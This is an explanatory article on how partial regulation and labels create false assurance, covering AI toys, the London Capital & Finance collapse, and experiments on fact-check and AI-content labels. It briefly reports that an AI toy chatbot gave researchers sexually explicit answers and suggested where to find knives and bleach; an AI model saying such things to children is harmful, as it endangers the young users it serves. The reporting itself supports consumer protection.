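# False assurance from partial regulation: how visible rules and safety checks make unregulated AI look checked

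## What partial regulation is and when trust in it is misplaced

Partial regulation applies rules or checks to some products, firms, activities or risks in a market but not to others. Most regulation is partial, and it can work well as long as people know roughly what it covers. When they do not, they may have false assurance, which means believing that someone has checked or protected something when nobody has, or that a check covered more than it did.

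The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a plastic rabbit with a chatbot inside, is an example of a partly regulated product. It is sold for children as young as 3. In the United States, an independent laboratory must test any toy for children of 12 or under, and the manufacturer or importer must certify it, according to guidance from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). The tests concern physical hazards. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the limits: at most 100 parts per million of lead in the toy, 90 in its paint, and 0.1 per cent of any of eight phthalates, which are chemicals that soften plastic. A safety certificate for such a toy therefore tells parents about its physical safety but not about what its chatbot says, which is outside the commission's work. In a speech to the toy trade, *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product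 Safety Commission*, Feldman (2026) said that the agency "is not a content regulator". When researchers from the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund talked to the bunny, it gave them sexually explicit answers and suggested where to look for knives and bleach (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026).

The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between what a regulator's rules cover and what they do not. It can separate one firm from another, but it can also divide a single object, as it does with the bunny, or a single firm. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which publishes a report on its own perimeter, notes that firms it authorises for regulated business may also carry on unregulated business, as London Capital & Finance did before it collapsed in 2019.

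Coverage is the share of items, or of risks, that a check reaches. These two shares can be very different. A lead test, for example, might reach every toy on a shelf but only one of the ways a toy can harm a child. Scope is the specific item, version, risk and date that a particular approval, test or certificate applies to. The version and date hardly matter for a block of plastic but matter a great deal for software, which the maker can alter after the sale. Pendley (2026) warns in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* that an AI teddy bear bought in November "may change by February".

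The opposite of false assurance is calibrated trust, rather than suspicion. Calibrated trust matches how reliable or well protected something is. A parent who relies on the lead test and supervises the chatbot has it. Someone who reads about the chatbot and stops believing in lead tests makes a different mistake, which is to trust the tests too little.

### Why rules stop where they do

A perimeter is not in itself a failure. Regulators work under a legal mandate, and Feldman argued that extending the commission's reach to psychological harm would risk exceeding the authority that Congress had set. (The speech also tied this restraint to the administration's policy of promoting AI innovation, so the boundary reflects a political choice as well as a legal limit.)

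New products are another cause. The FCA points out that firms develop services that legislators did not foresee, and that these generally fall outside the rules while they are being developed. The regulator then has limited powers to act, and usually receives data on an unregulated activity only after harm has occurred. Widening the perimeter takes time, adds to the regulator's workload and the industry's fees, and does not always prevent the harm, since well-resourced operators often move to another product. Leaving a low-risk activity unregulated may be the sensible decision.

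The range of products and activities that regulation covers also changes over time. HM Treasury (2026) recorded 15 July 2026 as the date on which buy-now-pay-later credit, the instalment loans that shops offer at the checkout, would come under the FCA. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) counts seven cryptoasset activities that a Treasury order of February 2026 brought into scope. TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the governor of New York signed a five-year ban on chatbot models in toys on 24 November 2026, to take effect in February. Any claim that people are mistaken about regulation therefore needs a date, because a shopper who assumed in June that the FCA oversaw instalment loans was wrong but could have been right by the end of July.

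### How people check AI

Much of the checking of AI happens outside the kind of product law that limits lead in toys. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Typically, the tester gives the system questions or tasks and scores its answers, for instance by counting how often it helps with a dangerous request. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, though its official name may differ (Britain's is now the AI Security Institute). A model can pass an evaluation or be tested by an institute without being licensed for sale.

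A certification mark is a seal or label stating that a product, firm or process met a named standard. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes researchers' proposal for new safety "kitemarks" for talking toys, named after the British quality seal. How useful such a mark would be to parents depends on what the standard includes.

### Four different errors

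People can misjudge partial regulation in at least four ways, which discussions of the subject often run together:

- Believing that an unregulated product is regulated. A saver assumes that the financial regulator supervises an online investment scheme because it supervises banks.
- Believing that real regulation protects more than it does. A customer of an authorised investment firm expects compensation when share prices fall.
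- Reading a mark about one property as a mark about safety in general. A shopper sees "organic" on a packet of biscuits and concludes that they are good for the heart.
- Taking the absence of a warning as a pass. A swimmer sees a sign about currents on one beach and supposes that the next beach, which has no sign, is safe.

Correcting one mistake about regulation may not correct another. The FCA's perimeter report distinguishes between people who wrongly believe they are dealing with an authorised firm and people who wrongly expect redress from the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints, or the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays out when firms fail. Looking the firm up in an official register would show whether it is authorised. This would do little for a customer who overestimates what authorisation brings, and might even reinforce the mistake by confirming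 that the firm is regulated. For example, the compensation scheme does not cover most consumer credit, although consumer credit is a regulated activity.

People can also misread a narrow mark even when they know it is genuine. Makers of AI toys reassure parents by stressing that they comply with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the US law on children's data. But compliance "does not guarantee safety", according to a commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute. A toy could handle a child's recordings as the law requires and still tell the child how to light a match.

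A missing warning contains no statement to misread. If lifeguards had inspected every beach and put up a sign wherever they found a current, the swimmer could reasonably infer that the second beach, which has no sign, has no current. The inference goes wrong only when nobody has inspected that beach, so the swimmer's mistake is about which beaches were inspected.

### False assurance, deception and safetywashing

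False assurance is a belief that an audience holds, and it can arise without anyone intending it, whereas deception is deliberate. Both occur when, for example, an unauthorised firm pretends to be authorised and a customer believes it. This is illegal, and the FCA treats it as a source of harm. Deception creates no false assurance if nobody believes the lie, and people can take a lot of false assurance from a label that is completely accurate.

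A true statement can give false assurance when it answers a slightly different question. In 2025, the Toy Association, which represents manufacturers, responded to warnings about AI toys by saying that toys from responsible companies must meet more than 100 strict federal safety standards and tests, including COPPA. *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (Veltman, 2025) quotes this response alongside complaints that the toys had discussed sex with researchers. The response can be accurate and still leave parents thinking that one of those tests covers what a toy says. The quotation doesn't show whether parents drew that conclusion or whether anyone wanted them to.

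Safetywashing, a term modeled on greenwashing, means presenting work as safety work when it is not. The essay *Beware safety-washing* uses the word more broadly, for misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that a company gives safety high priority, and lists "false security" among the resulting harms. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses it more narrowly, for improvements in an AI model's general ability that pass for improvements in its safety.

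Ren and colleagues showed how easily this can happen with benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. They combined chat models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score, then measured how closely the models' ranking by ability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. For MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to gauge how well a model fits human preferences, the correlation with general ability was 78.7 per cent, where 100 would mean identical rankings. A developer who trains a more capable model can therefore expect a better "alignment" score without doing anything specifically for safety. Such a developer may be cynical or may sincerely misunderstand the score. Ren and colleagues allow for both, describing the progress as "misrepresented" in one place and "misconstrued" in another.

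Safetywashing produces false assurance when somebody sees the score and concludes that the model has protections it lacks. Genuine safety work can have the same effect. The lead test on a talking toy is useful and competently done, but a parent can still assume it covers more than lead.

### What would count as evidence

To show false assurance, a study needs to measure how much protection people believe a product has and compare that with how much it actually has. Evidence of only one is not enough, since people's trust in a product may be deserved, and users of a badly protected product may know about the weak protection.

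An experiment on cryptoassets by FCA researchers comes close to the ideal. In *Cryptoasset Regulation and Consumer Decision-Making*, Belton, Sheth and colleagues (2025) asked 10,817 people to imagine having £1,000 to invest through an online platform, with bitcoin among the options. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read that the FCA did not regulate cryptoassets in the way it regulates most products, another read only that the FCA did regulate them, and the other two read fuller explanations. Everyone then judged six statements about protections as true or false. The researchers knew the right answers because they had set the rules of the imaginary market.

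Four of the protections did not exist in any version of the scenario, which makes the comparison simple:

| Protection that did not apply | Correct answers among people told "unregulated" | Difference among people told only "regulated" |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation scheme | 43.1% | −4 points |
| Complaint to the ombudsman about mis-selling | 31.7% | −6 points |
| Recovering losses from operational failures | 49.9% | −4 points |
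| Recovering losses from market performance | 57.4% | −2 points |

The word "regulated" alone thus left fewer people aware of what was missing. The effects are modest, and much of the misunderstanding was there already, since most people told that cryptoassets were unregulated also failed to say that the compensation scheme would not pay. The figures are also an imperfect measure of false assurance. Participants could answer "don't know", and did so 24 per cent of the time across all six questions, so some of the drop in correct answers may reflect new doubt rather than a new false belief.

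Belton and colleagues also report that people in the regulated groups understood the protections better overall, which seems to contradict the table. The remaining two statements probably explain much of the discrepancy. They concerned the safeguarding of customers' assets and the duty to meet FCA standards. These protections existed only in the regulated versions, so the correct answer was "true" there and "false" in the unregulated version. Anyone who tended to assume protection would have got these statements wrong in the unregulated group and right in the regulated groups, without understanding the protections any better.

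Participants told that cryptoassets were regulated also invested more imaginary money in them, between £11.92 and £17.56 on top of an average of £137.16. The increase alone does not show false assurance, because regulation brought two real protections in this scenario, and someone who understood them correctly might reasonably have invested more.

The experiment was about bitcoin, so applying its result to AI is an argument by analogy. Some figures on AI products do not show the same gap, even though they appear to. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated 27 per cent of test outputs from three AI toys as inappropriate for children, whereas only 4 per cent of parents whose children use such toys reported an inappropriate remark, and a further 33 per cent were unsure. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of outputs, some of which testers obtained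 by deliberately raising sensitive topics, and the second is a share of parents. More importantly, parents were asked what the toy had said, not who they thought had checked it. It would be better to ask parents whether they think a government agency examined the toy's conversation before the toy went on sale, and compare their answers with what the agency does.

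## What people conclude about items that carry no label

How much a missing warning should reassure people depends on how much checking went on, and a little probability makes this exact. Suppose that a share p of the products in a market is unsafe. A checker picks a share c of all the products at random, inspects them without error and puts a warning on each unsafe one. (Taking the unsafe ones off the market would have the same effect on what remains.) Safe products carry no warning, and neither do the unsafe products that the checker never reached. The chance that a product without a warning is unsafe is therefore:

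p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

If 300 out of 1,000 products are unsafe (p = 0.3), a checker who inspects 100 can expect to find 30 unsafe ones. That leaves 970 products without a warning, 270 of them unsafe, so the risk is about 28 per cent. A shopper who knows that 300 products are unsafe but believes that the checker inspected 900 would expect only 30 unsafe products among 730 without a warning, a risk of about 4 per cent. The gap between 4 and 28 per cent is the shopper's false assurance, and it comes entirely from overestimating how many products were inspected.

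Even 100 inspections lower the risk among the remaining products from 30 to 28 per cent, so people are right to trust those products slightly more. A rise in trust is false assurance only if it is larger than the inspections justify.

Partial warnings can do more harm than good when people overestimate how many products have been inspected. If 300 of 1,000 products are unsafe and none carry warnings, a shopper would put the risk of each product at 30 per cent. After 100 inspections, 30 of the unsafe products carry warnings. A shopper who knows how many were inspected puts the risk of the other 270 at 28 per cent, which raises the average estimate across all 300 unsafe products to 35 per cent. A shopper who believes 900 were inspected puts the risk of the same 270 at 4 per cent, and the average falls to 14 per cent, which is less accurate than the estimate without warnings.

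The misinformed shopper could notice a discrepancy, because 900 inspections should have produced about 270 warnings and there are only 30. But so few warnings can mean either that the checker inspected few products or that few products are unsafe. A shopper who is sure that 900 products were inspected will conclude that only about 3 per cent of all products are unsafe, and that a product without a warning has a 0.3 per cent chance of being unsafe.

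Real checks also miss some unsafe products. If an inspection catches only half of those it reaches, inspecting 90 per cent of the market finds no more unsafe products than inspecting 45 per cent perfectly, and the risk among products without a warning is 19 per cent. But a checker who starts with the most suspicious products will do better than the formula suggests.

### Approval marks

Approval marks should have the opposite effect. Suppose that the checker marks every product that passes, while those that fail stay on sale without a mark. The unmarked products then include all the unsafe ones, plus the safe ones that nobody inspected, and the chance that an unmarked product is unsafe is:

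p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

If 30 per cent of products would fail inspection, and a random half are inspected and marked if they pass, then 46 per cent of unmarked products would fail, compared with 30 per cent of the whole market. A mark on some products should therefore make people trust unmarked ones less.

People who have never heard of the mark will not draw that conclusion. They can infer nothing from its absence, so they will go on estimating 30 per cent. Others may assume that somebody screened everything before it went on sale and that the mark is an extra. If they think this screening removed 90 per cent of the unsafe products, they will put the risk that an unmarked product is unsafe at 4 per cent when it is really 46. That is a larger error than the one in the warning example.

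A checker can also use both labels, one for products that pass and a warning for those that fail. If a product then has neither, nobody has inspected it, so it is as risky as the average product was before any inspections.

| What the checker does | Chance that an unlabelled product is unsafe | With p = 0.3 and c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about unsafe products, or removes them | p(1 − c) / (1 − pc) | 18% |
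| Marks safe products only | p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)) | 46% |
| Marks safe products and warns about unsafe ones | p | 30% |

Fact-check warnings and "AI-generated" labels belong in the top row, at least for people who treat AI content as suspect. Privacy seals, cybersecurity labels and AI certification marks belong in the middle row. They should make people warier of unmarked products, so people who feel falsely assured about those products probably don't know about the mark or assume that everything is screened. Financial authorisation is also an approval mark, but it applies to a firm, and customers may think it covers everything the firm sells. Food supplements are the clearest case of people assuming that products are screened before sale. AI laws that require checks on some systems make it easy to assume that the rest are checked too. Published evaluations of AI models could fit the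 top or middle row, depending on whether the public hears about the bad results or the good ones.

### Warnings on news headlines

The implied truth effect is the rise in belief in unlabelled items when other items carry a warning. The name comes from Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Their Bayesian model is much like the one above but allows for mistakes by fact-checkers. In it, a reader always believes a headline less if it has a warning and more if it does not. They then tested this on the warnings that Facebook had begun attaching to false stories after the 2016 American election.

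In the summer of 2017, researchers showed 24 headlines, half true and half fabricated, to 5,271 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A control group saw no warnings. For the other participants, 6 of the 12 false headlines carried the words "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". Everyone rated each headline's accuracy, and the ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1. False headlines with a warning averaged 0.187, against 0.220 for false headlines in the control group. False headlines without a warning averaged 0.229, and true headlines, which never carried one, averaged 0.542, against 0.530 in the control group. This increase for headlines without a warning, called the implied truth effect, was about 0.01, roughly a third of the size of the warning's own effect. Some participants were also asked what a missing warning meant, and 21.5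 per cent of them thought that fact-checkers had checked and verified the headline.

A second experiment, in 2019, used a red "FALSE" stamp that was much harder to overlook. The 1,568 participants, who were willing to share political content on social media, saw 32 headlines and said whether they would consider sharing each one. The stamp appeared on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Participants who saw the stamps would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8 per cent of false headlines in the control group.

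Much of that rise was justified. The researchers had told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75 per cent of the headlines, and that those it found true would carry no stamp. Of the 20 headlines without a stamp, about 12 had passed a check and only 4 were false. The false share was therefore 20 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the control group, which matches the formula for p = 0.5 and c = 0.75. Participants who became more willing to share unstamped headlines were drawing a reasonable conclusion from what they knew, although they also became more willing to share the four false ones. In the same group, 38.3 per cent said that unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, which was true of most of them but not all.

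Pennycook and colleagues also included a group that saw "TRUE" stamps on 12 of the 16 true headlines. The share of participants who took unstamped headlines as verified dropped to 16 per cent. The group's willingness to share unstamped false headlines was 26.9 per cent, slightly below the control group's. The model predicts no change, so the small drop suggests that people were responding to something besides the probabilities. They may, for instance, have worried about how sharing an unstamped story would look.

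This is evidence for the reasoning in the model, but it does not test approval marks alone, because the "TRUE" stamps always appeared with "FALSE" ones.

Whether warnings reduce the overall spread of false headlines depends on coverage. In the second experiment, the stamp cut sharing of the false headlines that carried it by 13.7 percentage points and raised sharing of the unstamped ones by 6.4 points. These effects cancel out if about a third of false headlines carry the stamp, and below that share the total spread increases. Using the accuracy ratings from the first experiment, the break-even share is closer to a quarter. Both figures assume that the implied truth effect stays the same size when coverage is low. As Pennycook and colleagues note, it may shrink if people believe that most headlines go unchecked, so the danger is greatest where coverage is low and readers don't know it.

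Warnings also take time to appear, so coverage is lower at first. According to a leaked email from 2017, Facebook took more than three days to attach a warning after fact-checkers disputed a story. Until then, readers saw the story without a warning, perhaps next to older stories that had one.

### Labels on AI-generated images

Some AI-generated content is bound to go unlabeled. Most platforms rely on users to declare what they made with AI (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026, *That's another doom I haven't thought about*). Some platforms also read information that AI tools attach to an image file, but anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot.

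Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested the effects of incomplete labelling. In April 2025 they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts. Six contained real news photographs and six contained images made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. One group saw no labels. Two other groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

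Both labels reduced belief in the images that carried them, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary). Their wording made no detectable difference. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much (95 per cent confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100).

It is less clear that this rise made people worse at judging images. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that belief in real photographs rose by 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is an improvement. For unlabelled AI images, the rise was 0.011, which they could not distinguish from zero. The study was too small to establish that the two rises differed, so it is unclear how much of the extra trust went to fakes. The participants were also young, with an average age of 31, and unusually skilled with the internet.

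*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments with larger samples, in which 11,044 people in total evaluated political news posts. Partial labelling again made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts with AI images, even when the posts' claims were true.

Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong (2025), in *It Works When It Works*, found almost no overall change in how people saw unlabelled AI images. They suggest that seeing labels on some images led people to infer that the others were human-made, but also made them more sceptical of images in general, and that the two effects cancelled out. In the Bayesian model, this scepticism is a higher estimate of p. Suppose readers begin by thinking that 30 per cent of images are AI-generated and that labels reach half of those. If seeing labels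 doesn't change their estimate of the share of AI images, they would put the chance that an unlabelled image is AI-generated at 18 per cent. If it also raises that estimate to 46 per cent, the chance returns to 30 per cent. A study can therefore find no overall change even when people do draw inferences from missing labels.

Complete labelling would not remove every error. Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge true and false news claims, each shown with either a human-made or an AI-generated image. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels with some mistakes. People correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims that came with AI images when the image had a label, and 82.1 per cent when it did not. But with labels present, they were worse at rejecting false claims that came with human-made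 images and more reluctant to believe true claims that came with AI images.

The researchers found no sign that the mistake about human-made images was smaller in the group with correct labels than in the group with faulty ones, so it does not seem to depend on misjudging which images the labels cover. People apparently took a missing label as evidence about whether the claim was true, when it was only evidence about how the picture was made. A system that labels only AI images will not flag a genuine photograph with a false caption. People are making two of the errors that partial regulation produces. They read a label about one property as a verdict on another, and they treat a missing label as a sign that the item passed a check.

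### Why headlines may differ from images

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, looked for the same spillover in text. In their first experiment, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines, half of them written by ChatGPT. In one of the five groups, only half of the ChatGPT headlines carried a label, which directly tested partial labelling. The labels had no statistically significant effect on unlabelled headlines, whether a person or ChatGPT had written them.

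A second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, gave a difference of 0.04 on a six-point scale (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.11). It is a weak test of the implied truth effect. Its labels covered every AI-generated headline, and the researchers told all participants, including the control group, that any such headline would carry a label. Both groups therefore had the same reason to think an unlabelled headline was human-written.

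The second result is also compatible with effects as small as those in the other studies. Expressing each effect as a percentage of the whole rating scale makes this easier to see:

| Experiment | Effect on labelled items | Effect on unlabelled items | 95% confidence interval for unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment: fact-check warnings on headlines | −3.2 | +1.1 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
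| Pawelczyk and colleagues: AI labels on images | about −9 | +1.9 | 0.6 to 3.1 |
| Altay and Gilardi, second experiment: AI labels on headlines | −2.2 | +0.8 | −0.8 to 2.2 |

The label had only a small direct effect on headlines. If the spillover is usually between a fifth and a third of a label's direct effect, it would be about half a point on this scale for AI-generated headlines, and an experiment of this size would probably miss it. The null result is therefore good evidence against a large spillover for headlines, but not against a small one.

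One reason to still expect images and text to differ is that an "AI-generated" label means something different for each. A picture that appears to show an event is no evidence that the event took place if somebody generated it with AI, but a headline can be true whoever wrote it. Altay and Gilardi found that an "AI-generated" label reduced ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "False" label, so participants did not treat the two as equivalent. Because an "AI-generated" label is weak evidence about whether a headline is true, its absence should be weak evidence too.

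Other experiments on text support this explanation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave people policy messages and told some of them that an AI model or a human expert was the author. Nearly 95 per cent believed what they were told, but it made no significant difference to how persuasive or accurate they found the messages. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, however, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found that an AI label on a news article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale in a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. The label did not increase people's general concern about misinformation, so there was no sign of the wider scepticism that seems to offset the effect for images. But each participant read only one article, so the experiment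 could not show whether labels on some articles change how people judge unlabelled ones.

Readers' existing assumptions may also matter. Altay and Gilardi suggest that people expect a headline without a label to be human-written. If so, p is small before any labels appear, and a missing label can lower it only slightly. Under the formula, with coverage at one half, a missing label lowers p by about 12 percentage points if p starts at 30 per cent, but by only about 2 if it starts at 5 per cent.

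Difficulty in spotting AI is a less convincing explanation for why people depend on labels for images. It cannot by itself account for a difference between images and text, because people have much the same difficulty with both. For images, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at faces. They found that responses varied with the label but did not clearly differ between real and AI-generated faces. For text, *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) reports no significant effect when AI had altered posts without disclosure, and concludes that readers cannot detect AI involvement unaided.

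### From believing a post to trusting a product

These experiments all measured what people thought of a piece of content: whether a headline was accurate, whether an event had happened or whether they would share a post. None measured whether people thought an AI product was safe. Even the experiments on AI labels were about content that AI produced, so applying any of these results to partly regulated AI systems is an argument by analogy. Pennycook and colleagues' question about unlabelled headlines carries over best, because it was about whether anyone had checked them.

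The effect could be larger or smaller for products. Readers can judge a headline partly by what they already know. In the first fact-checking experiment, true headlines scored 0.536 on average and false ones 0.214, a difference about ten times as large as the effect of the warning. Someone choosing between two chatbots has much less information about their safety, and may rely more heavily on whether they carry labels. But a company buying an AI system has more reason to ask who tested it than someone scrolling past a headline has to find out whether anyone checked it. People also seldom see AI products as participants saw these posts, in a single series with warnings on only some of them. A shopper who never sees a warning on any AI product has no reason to read anything into the lack of one, so any belief that the product passed a check must come from somewhere else, such as the seller's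 reputation.

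## How a regulated firm lends credibility to unregulated products

If a regulator has authorised a firm for one kind of business, customers may assume that its other products are sound too. This is the halo effect, in which an unregulated product gains credibility from its link with a regulated firm or product. It played a part in the failure of London Capital & Finance (LCF), a British company that collapsed in January 2019 after taking about £237 million from 11,625 people.

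### How London Capital & Finance came to be authorised

LCF sold mini-bonds, which are loans from members of the public to a company. The company pays a fixed rate of interest for a fixed term, and the lender cannot sell the bond. LCF lent the money on to other companies. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) on the firm, LCF did not need authorisation for this business.

LCF's authorisation came from a different line of work. The firm began under the Office of Fair Trading, which oversaw consumer credit until April 2014, when the FCA took over that role and about 50,000 firms. The Treasury later ordered an independent investigation by a former Court of Appeal judge, whose *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation* (Gloster, 2020) describes LCF's application. LCF applied for full authorisation in October 2015. A few months later it asked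 to add corporate finance, but it dropped that request on hearing that it would cause delay, and narrowed the application to credit broking, which means introducing borrowers to lenders. The FCA authorised it on 7 June 2016 and later also allowed it to advise on and arrange certain investments.

A business plan that LCF sent to the FCA in October 2016 put its income from regulated business at £0 for both 2015 and 2016. But authorisation helped LCF advertise. A company in Britain can generally advertise an investment only if it is authorised or if an authorised firm approves the advertisement, and LCF had been relying on other firms for that approval. Once authorised, it could issue its own advertisements and state in them that the FCA authorised and regulated it.

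| Part of LCF's business | Position |
|---|---|
| Credit broking | Regulated by the FCA |
| Advertising the bonds | Subject to FCA rules that advertisements must be fair, clear and not misleading |
| Issuing the bonds and lending out the money | Outside FCA regulation |
| Managing tax-free savings accounts (ISAs) | Approved by the tax authority, HMRC, and outside FCA regulation |

More than a third of bondholders came to LCF through websites that compared savings rates. In a typical example, an LCF product paying 8.95 per cent headed a list in which bank and building society accounts paid around 2 per cent. LCF funded these sites, although they looked independent. They led to LCF's website and brochures, where the FCA identified six main selling points: a high fixed rate, careful selection of borrowers, security over the borrowers' assets, no apparent hidden fees, tax-free returns and FCA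 authorisation. The claim of authorisation was true, but several of the others were false. LCF lent to 12 companies, all connected with one another, without meaningful checks, and undisclosed fees took 25.5 per cent of every pound invested.

LCF gained another official link in November 2017, when HMRC approved it as an ISA manager. LCF's bonds did not qualify for an ISA, but neither HMRC nor the FCA checked. In little more than a year, 8,388 people put £108 million into the ISA bonds, about 46 per cent of all the money LCF raised. Some bondholders told Gloster that they had taken the ISA as a sign of scrutiny by both the FCA and HMRC.

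The FCA ordered LCF to withdraw its advertising in December 2018, and the firm went into administration the following month. The administrators warned that bondholders might recover as little as 20 per cent of their money, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021). The government later took the rare step of setting up a compensation scheme, but it had not promised one when people invested, so their belief that they were protected was still wrong.

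### What customers took the authorisation to mean

A substantial proportion of the bondholders who contacted the investigation said they would not have invested if the FCA had not regulated LCF. Many said regulation had given them some comfort that their money was safe. More than 1,000 people, most of them bondholders, emailed the investigation, and about 175 bondholders attended a public meeting.

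The testimony is extensive, but it does not measure the size of the halo effect, because the bondholders chose whether to write in and did so after losing money. Most were also concerned about compensation, which gave them a reason to stress the regulator's role. LCF's sales do not measure the effect either, because the advertising and high interest rates were attracting people throughout. Sales were already rising in 2015, before authorisation, then accelerated in 2016 and rose again after HMRC's approval in 2017.

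Some customers who wanted to know about the bonds looked LCF up in the FCA's public register of authorised firms. The register correctly showed that the firm was authorised, but they found it hard to use and could not tell from it that the bonds were unregulated. Gloster concluded that the entry encouraged people to believe that LCF, including its bond business, was respectable.

Others rang the FCA's helpline. In January 2017, a caller aged over 70, who thought that 8 per cent interest "seems rather a lot", wanted to know whether LCF was "legit". The call-handler gave the impression that an authorised firm was unlikely to be running a scam, and suggested ringing LCF on the number in the register to confirm that it was the same company. That check would have exposed an impostor using LCF's name, but not any problem with LCF itself.

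In March 2017, another caller asked whether a relative could withdraw from an LCF investment. The caller already knew that the Financial Services Compensation Scheme did not cover it, but the call-handler still gave false assurance about the firm's honesty, saying that the business appeared to be regulated and so did not appear to be a scam.

Call-handlers also wrongly told some callers that the compensation scheme covered LCF's bonds. Gloster found this in "a limited number of instances", and in many other calls the advice was correct. In July 2016, one call-handler told a caller to be very cautious and to report LCF to Action Fraud, the national reporting service. That call-handler also alerted the FCA's supervisors, who closed the case as an error because LCF was not exceeding its permissions. The investigators read a sample of the calls, so their findings do not establish how often callers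 received bad advice. An internal FCA review counted 611 consumer queries about LCF.

### What the regulator overlooked

Customers treated the authorisation as covering the whole firm, but many FCA staff acted as if they were responsible only for its regulated business. One person rang the FCA at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns, including that LCF might be a pyramid scheme. In July 2018, a call-handler did pass serious allegations to the supervisors. They closed the case, apparently without looking at LCF's accounts, noting that the concerns related to the "firm's unregulated activities" and were within the FCA's tolerance for risk.

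Some FCA requirements apply to everything an authorised firm does, including its unregulated business. The firm must be "fit and proper", which includes running its affairs soundly and minimising the risk that anyone uses its business for financial crime. Bondholders who reasoned that the FCA had a duty to keep dishonest firms off its register were therefore largely right about the rules, but they wrongly assumed that somebody had checked LCF's main business against those rules.

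The FCA said in its 2018/19 perimeter report, which the House of Commons Treasury Committee quoted, that its powers over authorised firms' unregulated activities were generally more limited, and that supervising those activities as closely as regulated ones would ignore a choice Parliament had made. It also told the investigation that it had to set priorities with finite resources. Gloster accepted this, but not that it excused the failures over LCF, because the FCA had received repeated warnings about the firm.

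A 2012 paper for the leadership of the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority, had already listed "halo issues" among the dangers of the regulatory perimeter. It described firms that gain an unwarranted benefit from their links with regulated activities, which could mislead consumers about the firms' other services. Gloster found that senior managers understood the problem but did not make sure the staff who dealt with LCF understood it too.

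### Is the halo effect inevitable?

FCA guidance already said that a firm naming the FCA as its regulator in an advertisement should make clear which matters in the advertisement the FCA does not regulate. FCA staff wrote to LCF about its advertising on six dates between January 2016 and August 2017. They treated each problem separately and did not ask whether LCF might be using its authorisation mainly to sell bonds.

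In October 2023, the FCA publicly censured LCF for misleading advertising. It found that LCF had featured its authorised status so prominently that the bonds gained an "unmerited 'halo effect'". A true statement can therefore help make an advertisement misleading under British rules. The FCA acknowledged that LCF might have knowingly taken part in defrauding its bondholders, but it judged the advertisements misleading whether or not there was a fraud. It would have imposed a substantial fine and sought about £237.2 million in restitution if the firm had been solvent.

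The House of Commons Treasury Committee had gone further in 2021, concluding that the halo effect "appears to be inevitable" as long as authorised firms can also do unregulated business. It repeated its 2019 recommendation that the FCA should make such firms explain the risks of their unregulated business to customers. Gloster had told the committee much the same, but left the FCA to work out how to do this.

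The committee was drawing a lesson from one very bad case and had no measurement of the effect. The effect may well be "inevitable" in the sense that some customers will always judge a product by its seller, but it may not always be large, and warnings may not be the only remedy. If the problem is that a firm mixes regulated and unregulated business, a regulator can sometimes end the mixture. The committee welcomed the FCA's "use it or lose it" programme, which aims to remove permissions that firms do not use. A firm like LCF, with no regulated income, would be an obvious candidate. But the programme would not address a bank that does a lot of regulated business and also sells an unregulated product.

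Another possibility is to make the boundary easier to understand. Jonathan Davidson, a former head of supervision at the FCA, told the committee that his job would have been easier if the FCA, the ombudsman and the compensation scheme all covered the same things. A customer would then need to ask one question instead of three.

### Deposit insurance in the United States

In the United States, customers can make a similar mistake about deposit insurance. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) pays depositors, normally up to $250,000 each, when an insured bank fails. It does not pay when some other company fails, even if that company keeps its customers' money in an insured bank.

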